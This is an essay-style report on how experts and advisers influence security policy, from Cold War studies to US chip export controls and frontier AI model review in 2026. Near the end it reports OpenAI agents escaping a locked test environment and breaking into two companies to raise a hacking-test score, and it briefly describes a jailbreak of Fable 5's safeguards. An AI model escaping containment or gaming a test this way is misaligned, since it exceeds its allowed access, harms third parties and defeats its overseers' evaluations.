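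The researchers wanted to know whether hawkish advisers made conflictual decisions more likely. They defined hawkishness as a general readiness to use force, which isn't the same as urging a government to build a particular weapon faster. They couldn't survey the advisers, so they estimated each person's hawkishness from their background. They drew on Cold War surveys of American foreign policy leaders that recorded views on the use of force, along with age, education, party and military service. They used a statistical model to find which backgrounds went with hawkish answers, then scored every president and adviser. For each meeting, they averaged the advisers' scores, giving more weight to those who spoke more.

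Their estimates imply 0.14 conflictual decisions per meeting with the most dovish mix of advisers and 0.42 with the most hawkish. The difference between two ordinary meetings would be much smaller. The president's own score made almost no difference, although eight presidents are too few to settle that. Presidents also seemed to want advice. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of their remarks were requests for information or opinions.

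An adviser's post matters as well as their outlook. Schub argues in *Informing the Leader* (2022) that analysts can often count and locate an adversary's forces but find its politics harder to assess, so advisers who deal with military matters can sound more certain. This would put many safety-minded advisers at a disadvantage, because the case for an agreement usually depends on predicting what a rival will accept. Jost and colleagues still found that hawkishness had an effect after accounting for how many people at each meeting came from the Defense Department, the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies.

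These results suggest that who attends a meeting matters, but they are much less informative about physicists. The background data would hardly distinguish Edward Teller from Hans Bethe, who gave opposite advice on the test ban. Both were men born in the same decade, with doctorates and no military career. The study also covers only meetings that the president attended, so it leaves out earlier work such as the campaign that put the hydrogen bomb on Truman's agenda in October 1949.

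### Whether groups are more cautious

Many people expect a committee to be more careful than a single leader. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, using three large group experiments on habits of mind that make conflict more likely. People take bigger risks when they are losing, and they are more likely to think someone hurt them on purpose when the harm is greater. They think less of a proposal when it comes from an opponent, which psychologists call reactive devaluation.

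Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals, whether or not one member was in charge. Diverse groups did no better, and their members were slightly more likely to disagree. The Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022) reports that groups may even take bigger risks than individuals when they are losing.

Reactive devaluation is a particular problem for safety-minded advisers, since many of them recommend agreements that a rival must also accept. But these were online tasks, without the stakes or the technical evidence of a real weapons decision. They give little reason to think that a committee by itself will restrain a leader, but they don't count against PSAC, which was useful to Eisenhower because its members knew things he didn't.

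### Who cites research, and who acts on it

Scientists have often had to win over Congress as well as the president. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science about 196 more times over the next two years.

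The parties also cited mostly different papers. Only 5 to 6 per cent appeared in both parties' documents, about half the share the researchers would expect if party made no difference. Differing trust in scientists may be part of the reason. In a survey of about 3,500 officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, 96 per cent of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 per cent of Republicans.

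Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, followed this up by examining papers that policy documents had cited at least twice. Of these, 6.7 per cent were cited by both parties, against an expected 14.1 per cent. The overlap was about half the expected rate in economics, but only 20 to 25 per cent of it in computer science. Papers that both parties cited were usually older and less likely to be preprints, which researchers post before peer review. That is discouraging for AI safety researchers, whose field moves quickly and relies heavily on preprints. But the congressional documents stop at the beginning of 2021, before most of the current argument about AI, so they can't show how the parties treat AI safety research now.

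A citation doesn't prove influence either, because legislators can look for a paper after they have made up their minds. Weapons decisions also depend on secret studies that no public document cites.

An experiment in Brazil comes closer to measuring influence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) took 1,818 mayors who were going to a convention and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Attending raised the chance that a municipality was using the letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 per cent. Because most invited mayors did not attend, this implies a difference of only about 4 points between the invited and uninvited groups.

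In a second experiment, 764 municipal officials were willing to give up about $36 on average to learn the results of a study on early childhood programmes. They changed their beliefs more when the study was large, although about a quarter didn't change them at all.

Research can therefore change what politicians do, at least when the policy is cheap and simple and a trusted organisation presents the evidence. The mayors had no rival experts telling them that the letters were dangerous, and they did not have to worry about a foreign enemy gaining an advantage. Experts on weapons also have weaker evidence, because nobody can run a randomised trial of a test ban.

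### Leaders choose their advisers

Leaders can pick advisers who already agree with them, so a decision that matches the advice is weaker evidence that the advisers had influence. To see how much weaker, using made-up numbers, suppose there is an even chance that a president's advisers have influence. Decisions match their advice 95 per cent of the time if they do, and only as often as the president already agreed with them if they don't. The table shows the probability that the advisers have influence, given one matching decision.

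| How often the president already agreed with the advisers | Chance that they have influence, after one match |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 51 per cent |

When the advisers are like-minded, a match is almost worthless as evidence.

Appointments are only part of the problem. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Advisors* that leaders also design the decision-making process to regulate their advisers' influence. Lyndon Johnson, for example, shut Vice President Hubert Humphrey out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. Advisers may also speak up more when they expect the leader to be receptive.

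The study of Cold War meetings deals with much of this. Jost and colleagues compared meetings under the same president and allowed for the topics discussed. They found at least five times as much variation in hawkishness within administrations as between them, so presidents weren't simply appointing people as hawkish as themselves. *Foreign Policy Appointments* mentions two other reasons for an appointment, a stronger position in international bargaining and better standing at home. In a test that didn't use the meetings, Jost and colleagues also found that the United States got into more military disputes in months when its senior advisers were more hawkish.

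They can't rule out selection completely. A president who had already decided to be tough could have called in the hawks for that reason, and controlling for the topic wouldn't reveal it. The Brazilian experiment avoids this problem because mayors were invited at random, but no president would let researchers assign advisers that way.

For historical cases, it helps to ask why the leader picked the adviser. GAC members took their seats more than two years before the hydrogen bomb became an urgent question, so Truman can't have chosen them for the advice they gave on it in 1949. If he had followed that advice, that would have been fairly good evidence that they influenced him. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, admired Teller, so his support for missile defence is much weaker evidence that scientists changed Reagan's mind.

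### How researchers apply nuclear history to AI

Even a well-measured effect on Cold War presidents might not carry over to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Some writers borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that rival powers could deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Others look for warnings, as Toby Ord did when he noted that Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos and concluded that AI developers shouldn't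 put off safety work in the hope of keeping a long lead. Old proposals such as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan can also make ambitious new ones seem less eccentric.

The review has a selection problem of its own. Hatz included only works that engaged with the nuclear domain and made recommendations for AI, and people who think the comparison is useless rarely write such works. The 43 works show how researchers use nuclear history, but we can't tell from them how often its lessons are right.

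Matthijs Maas studied arms control for military AI in 2019. According to Hatz, Maas rejected the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but accepted that military uses could start one. He and several other writers thought software would be hard to verify. Hatz reports that where formal inspection won't work, this literature relies on norms, openness between rivals and communities of experts. If that is right, experts may matter more for AI agreements than they did for the test ban, when governments could at least argue about how many inspections to allow. But expert communities can't replace inspection for a government that thinks its rival will cheat.

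Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between AI and nuclear technology outweigh the similarities. They accept that both need scarce physical inputs, with nuclear weapons requiring bomb-grade uranium or plutonium and AI requiring advanced chips. But a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, while there is no similar line between peaceful and harmful AI. Companies and governments also play very different roles in the two fields. In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should stop trying to restrict access to the technology and concentrate on rules for how states and companies behave.

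Their argument is mostly about whether governments can control AI. The same differences can have other effects on whether governments will listen to experts.

### Differences that affect expert influence

Private ownership of AI probably makes it harder for safety-minded advisers to influence policy. The American government owned its bombs, so Eisenhower could order a halt to nuclear tests. Officials who want to limit AI must regulate companies that can lobby and sue, and they rely on those companies for much of what they know about the newest models. Outside advisers lack the kind of access PSAC had to secret weapons data, unless a company or a law grants it. Experts inside the companies, however, can sometimes get a safeguard adopted without persuading any official. A government also can't end their careers by withdrawing a clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer, although their employers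 can dismiss them.

Nuclear scientists had laboratories to protect, but few expected to get rich from new weapons. Many leading AI experts draw salaries from AI companies or own shares in them. This should mostly help hawkish advisers, since it gives many of the people who know the technology best a reason to want fewer limits. It also lets critics dismiss these experts' requests for regulation as attempts to keep out smaller competitors. Experts may be more convincing when they ask for rules that would clearly cost them money. In foreign policy, as Jost and colleagues note, a hawk who argues against conflict may persuade people better than a dove would, but on average advisers argue in line with their known views.

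Open publication makes it easier for safety-minded advisers to be heard. Truman's secrecy order stopped the GAC's members from making their case publicly, while AI researchers can publish an experiment and show it to a legislator without a security clearance. But openness also makes limits harder to enforce. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, and Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Leo Szilard faced an early version of this problem when he urged physicists to keep their work on fission secret. Katja Grace, whose 2015 study Hatz reviews, judged that he had limited or ambiguous success at best.

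Nixon could give up biological weapons easily because hardly anyone relied on them. Businesses and ordinary people use AI every day, so any broad limit would have many opponents. Restricting only the harmful uses is also hard, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Commercial use therefore makes things harder for advisers who want to slow AI down. It may help those who ask for safety tests, because governments already regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations without banning them. According to Hatz, the works on domestic safety rules were quite optimistic because such rules could build on frameworks like these.

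Disagreement about whether the danger is real may hurt safety-minded advisers most. After Hiroshima nobody doubted that atomic bombs could destroy cities, and experts argued mainly about what the Soviets would do. Some leading machine learning scientists have signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but other experts think such fears are baseless. A leader who doesn't want limits on AI can easily find a qualified person to say they are unnecessary.

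This makes Szilard and Niels Bohr a closer match for today's AI safety researchers than Bethe was in 1958. They warned about a weapon that nobody had yet used, and they failed. Scientists won their fight in Congress only after August 1945. Advisers who can't yet prove a danger can still ask the government to measure it, which commits a doubtful leader to much less than a ban would. If the tests then find something alarming, their advice could gain support without a catastrophe like the one that preceded nuclear controls.

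## Chip export controls and model review in the United States, 2022 to 2026

Many AI researchers who worry about safety have supported two American policies. Export controls limit China's access to the chips needed for advanced AI. Pre-release review lets the government test frontier models, the most capable in existence, before the public can use them. President Biden imposed the controls, which slow a rival, in October 2022. Review can be said to slow America, and President Trump approved a voluntary form of it only in June 2026, after a new model had shown how well AI could find flaws in software.

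### The analysts behind the 2022 chip controls

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, and factories around the world need American tools or software to make such chips. The United States could therefore cut off China's supply if officials found the legal means.

The first Trump administration had trouble finding technical experts. In 2019 it barred companies from supplying American technology to the Chinese firm Huawei without a licence, but suppliers argued that goods shipped from other countries weren't American exports. In 2020 officials used the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere with American technology, to stop Taiwan's leading chipmaker, TSMC, from selling to Huawei.

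The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the next step to two groups of analysts. One was Congress's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where Chris McGuire led research and which recommended export controls on China in 2021. The other was Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), run by Jason Matheny, where Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and others wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to restrict chips and the machines that make them. By 2021 all five people named here had joined the Biden administration.

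The government was already open to chip controls. During the presidential transition, staff had been told to work on controls for chipmaking machines, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the work. The former analysts extended the plan to AI chips and applied the foreign direct product rule to China as a whole. Chhabra secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments. By early 2022 Biden had approved the controls, although he wanted them kept narrow.

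House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China responded with large military exercises. That month officials privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. One former official said the exercises had created an "enabling environment", but Biden had approved the controls months before, so the crisis mainly affected the timing. The full rules followed on 7 October. They set a presumption of denial for China, meaning officials would normally refuse a licence.

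### What AI safety researchers contributed

The former CSET analysts were hawkish advisers on this decision. Sullivan said in September 2022 that America's lead over China should be as large as possible. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the controls as designed to degrade China's AI capabilities over time. The fear that developers might lose control of their own systems played no visible part in the official case for the controls.

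Some of the people involved took that fear seriously. Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which studied threats to human survival, including AI. But safety arguments probably added little, because Biden and Sullivan already wanted to compete hard with China. According to The Wire China, Biden told his team to "go for the jugular".

The analysts' expertise seems to have mattered more than their motives. The first Trump administration had already restricted Chinese chipmakers, and Washington would probably have continued to do so without the analysts. But it might have targeted them one company at a time, without restricting AI chip sales to China. Much of the evidence comes from former officials describing their own project, and they may exaggerate what they achieved.

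Safety researchers had their own reason to support the controls, because a developer with a comfortable lead can hold back a model for more tests without falling behind. This works only if the developer uses its lead that way, which the 2022 rules did not require American companies to do. The controls also set back hopes for an agreement with Beijing, because China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. Khan had told the Senate in 2021 that the United States should control chips but also look for ways to cooperate with China and avoid a race to the bottom. The government pursued chip controls much more vigorously than cooperation.

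### How Nvidia won concessions

Under Biden, the hawkish experts won most of their arguments with industry. Nvidia designed slower chips for China, the A800 and H800, and the Commerce Department banned those too in October 2023. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had proposed allowing a chip about as powerful as the A800, but other departments and the White House overruled her. Nvidia's lobbyists opposed any limit, and one former Commerce official thought they would have done better to argue about where to set it. The companies that make chipmaking machines took that approach and kept a lot of their Chinese business.

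In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which controlled sales of AI chips worldwide. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's AI adviser, campaigned against it, and the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

By then the hawkish experts were losing their regular route into government. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, who ran technology policy on the National Security Council, after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The administration later closed Feith's directorate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, lost at least 30 per cent of its policy and licensing staff. A former official told The Wire China that the situation was like trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists.

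Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could take his case directly to Trump. In August 2025 the administration reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", which two analysts thought sounded very much like Nvidia's private talking points. When a leader drops a recent policy and repeats a visitor's argument, that is fairly good evidence of the visitor's influence. But Trump also wanted a trade deal with China, and export controls gave him something to bargain with.

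The case for selling China more chips was reasonable. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the diffusion rule at the Pentagon, acknowledged that tight restrictions can leave gaps in the market for Chinese companies to fill. Nvidia claimed that the Biden controls had enriched Huawei. Khan replied that if Nvidia sold China weakened versions of its next chip, the B300, Chinese companies could buy more of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, calculated that even at half its performance, a B300 would beat the H100.

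In January 2026 the government loosened the controls again. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, chips such as Nvidia's H200, which had faced a presumption of denial, could now get a case-by-case review. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, one of which partly answers Khan. Exporters have to show that the total processing power they send to China won't exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States. That limit is still generous, because Chinese buyers would get a third of the combined total if exporters used all of it.

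### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia, and use it over the internet. In May 2026 officials confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences to obtain advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the licence requirement did not stop a subsidiary from renting chips that someone else owned.

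A new rule covered rented computing power from 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

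Hawkish experts had wanted a rule like this for years, but its timing probably owed more to a scandal. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reported that the rule followed closer scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage affair involving Nvidia. The idea was already available, since the House had passed a bill on remote access in January. The rule also had strong sponsors. BIS (2026) announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own rule. Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits this case well.

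### Mythos and the Treasury

Pre-release review had a much weaker start. In 2023 Biden signed an order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. After that, companies could still volunteer their models for testing at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the White House showed little interest in AI safety.

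In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected companies, including banks, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chairman, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Bessent went on to lead much of the government's response. He was an unlikely sponsor for safety-minded advisers, but a model that could break into banks' software threatened the financial system he was responsible for.

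Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract at the time, so officials had little reason to trust its claims. They did not have to rely on those claims, because Anthropic had shared the model with the government.

Officials disagreed about how far model review should go. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. Humans First, a conservative group, organised a letter asking Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed it.

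### The order Trump refused to sign

The draft order that came out of these arguments was mild. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked copy. Most of it directed agencies to protect the government's own computers and hire more security specialists. It also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

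The section on models set up a voluntary process. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would lead classified tests to decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model qualified, then give the government access for up to 90 days before public release. The draft stated that the section did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

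Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign the order. Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, had both indicated support. Bannon's group had asked for mandatory tests, and the draft gave it only part of what it wanted. Sacks had left his White House post in March, but officials briefed him anyway. According to a Washington Post report, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), he told them he could accept the order but wanted a shorter period of access.

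The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Officials called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on planes. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

Accounts of what changed his mind conflict. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) summarises Politico's version, in which Sacks called Trump that morning without White House staff knowing. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also helped persuade him. But the Post placed their calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone the signing and before he told his staff that the order couldn't go forward. Axios reported in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* that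 all three men spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk said he had talked to Trump only after the decision and didn't know what was in the order. Meta said Zuckerberg's call also came afterwards. Semafor reported that Musk and others also appealed to staff at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

Sacks's part is therefore much better established than Musk's or Zuckerberg's. Trump may also have needed little persuading. One of Axios's sources said that he "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a common insult for people who expect AI to end in disaster.

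Sacks warned Trump that the reviews would slow American companies and could let China win the race. According to the Post, he also argued that the reviews would delay minor updates to existing models and that a future president could abuse them. Officials who had worked on the draft replied that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates wouldn't be delayed, and that the order wouldn't bind a future president anyway. Some officials warned that, without reviews, China could use the new models to attack the United States.

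The opponents' best argument was that a voluntary system might become compulsory in practice, because few companies would dare to release a model while officials still had doubts about it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accepted that this could happen. They also acknowledged that 90 days is a long time when companies are racing, and that the testers might not keep up, since companies had recently released six models in three months. But they pointed out that officials would intervene even without an order, and would have no settled rules to follow. The White House had reportedly already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that the next scare would lead to overreach.

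### What survived on 2 June

Twelve days later, Trump signed without a ceremony a revised order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It kept most of the draft.

| | Draft of May 2026 | Order of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory approval of models | Not authorised | Not authorised |
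| How officials identify covered models | Classified tests led by the NSA | Classified tests, with the final decision by the NSA's director |
| Sharing of software flaws | Clearinghouse led by the Treasury | Clearinghouse led by the Treasury |

Technology companies had reportedly pushed for 14 days, so they got most of the cut they wanted. But the cut may be smaller than it looks, because the order counts the 30 days back from the date when a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the public release may come later.

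Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* notes that another change gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, a named role in designing the tests. This partly addressed the complaint that the Treasury had no expertise in the subject.

The order was weaker than Biden's in that companies could decline to take part, but it offered the government access to the models themselves, while Biden's had required companies to hand over their own test results. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* quotes a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, calling the order "an immense shift". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

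### The restrictions of summer 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials restricted a frontier model without using the order. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology with safeguards against misuse for hacking. It offered Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a smaller group. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

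According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow. It says the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws, and had turned up a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic added that other public models could find these flaws without a jailbreak.

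Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power that month. But the company wanted the power to be based on a law with a transparent and fair process.

The Commerce Department used export control law, which lets it send a single company a private letter saying that it needs a licence, without first making a public rule. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never before against a particular AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis uncertain. The letter covered all foreigners, though it relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

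A more basic problem was whether using a model counts as exporting it. The law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. That would probably cover a foreign employee who handles a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. An ordinary user sees only the model's answers, not its weights. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on a very large number of those answers, a method called distillation. But the Commerce Department has generally not treated the mere possibility of extracting technology as an export.

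The diffusion rule would have given officials a better basis, because it put some model weights on the control list, but Trump's own administration had rescinded it. For rented chips, the November rule controlled the chips in the data centre, so officials did not have to treat remote use as an export.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then, OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 government-approved companies at the administration's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. It had been discussing the release with officials before Anthropic received its letter, so the letter can't fully explain its caution. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer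 treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had warned OpenAI not to release the model without approval.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. In early July OpenAI announced a full release. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved it, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to the June order. This was legally correct, since no published order had restricted OpenAI, but in practice the company had waited until officials were satisfied.

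Sacks had warned in May that voluntary review might turn into a licensing system. Something close to one appeared within weeks, but it came from export control law and private requests. The order's promise did not cover these, because it applied only to the order's own section on models. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). So far, Frazier and Rozenshtein's prediction of overreach looks more accurate than the fear that the order itself would become a licensing system.

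### Demonstration against argument

Trump was president both when the government revoked Biden's testing requirement and when it asked for early access to models 16 months later. Safety-minded experts had argued for testing throughout, with little effect on him. The situation changed in April 2026, when a model could do something alarming and officials and banks could check this for themselves. This is strong evidence that a demonstrated capability did more than expert argument to change the government's position.

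Public opinion is a possible rival explanation. In a poll of Republican voters published on 22 May, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models for safety before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, ran the poll, but other surveys also found widespread worry about AI. Such worry may help explain why Trump came back to the order after cancelling it. It does less to explain why the Treasury and the Federal Reserve acted within weeks of the Mythos announcement, or why the order dealt with hacking when voters were more worried about jobs and children.

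Expert work still shaped the response. Companies had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, and Ball and Frazier had publicly proposed giving the government a short period to examine models before release. When Mythos made officials want a policy quickly, these ideas were available. Without them, the first response might have looked more like the June letter to Anthropic.

The demonstration also limited what safety-minded advisers gained. Mythos had shown that a model could break into computers, so the government decided to test for that, and the tests in the June order cover only "advanced cyber capabilities". Researchers who worry that developers could lose control of AI got no tests for that risk. The demonstration also did not protect the order from Sacks, who accepted that the danger from Mythos was real but thought companies were already dealing with it by holding such models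 back.

People can also disagree about what a demonstration means. Sacks considered the Fable jailbreak a cyber weapon, while Anthropic considered it a routine bug search. Before the summer, officials had watched access to Mythos more closely than access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the British government's testers had found GPT-5.5 almost as capable.

Biden approved the 2022 chip controls before any AI model had alarmed the public, because the analysts were offering him and his national security adviser a practical way to do something they already wanted. Three years later the military case for the controls was much the same, but Trump was more interested in trade, and Huang got the H20 back on sale.

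## AI company staff who asked the US government for limits, 2026

The people who build frontier models understand them better than almost any official does. During 2026 many of them asked the US government to help limit their own industry. In June they asked for an option to pause, and by November one company's chief executive had outlined a law. The government responded with a voluntary agreement, a task force and a study of the risks.

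### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over a contract. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack with no human involved. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused. That label is meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for spying or sabotage, and it would have kept military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

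Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatened civil liberties. Pentagon officials replied that the law already limited what they could do and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military decisions. The officials had a point, since aircraft makers don't approve missions, but Anthropic was only declining to sell something, and the Pentagon was free to buy it elsewhere.

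Anthropic refused to change its terms. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. The litigation continued.

Anthropic kept its limits but almost immediately lost a customer to a competitor. Any AI company that slowed down alone would face the same problem. The dispute also showed that even when AI experts have no security clearance to revoke, the government can punish them by threatening their employer's business.

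### The requests of June

On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By then Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone.

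Six days later, Amodei called for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The order Trump had signed on 2 June covered only cyberattacks, and companies could ignore it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. They had reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a hacking test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had made the company pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

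In 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

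The statement had more than 1,200 signatures by 29 July, according to Fortune (2026). By comparison, Szilard's petition of July 1945 had 70 signatures and never reached Truman. The 2026 signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman). Amodei also signed, as did Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Dean Ball, the former White House AI adviser, who by then worked at OpenAI.

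OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced a count by company from the first evening:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
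| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 per cent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 per cent |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 per cent |

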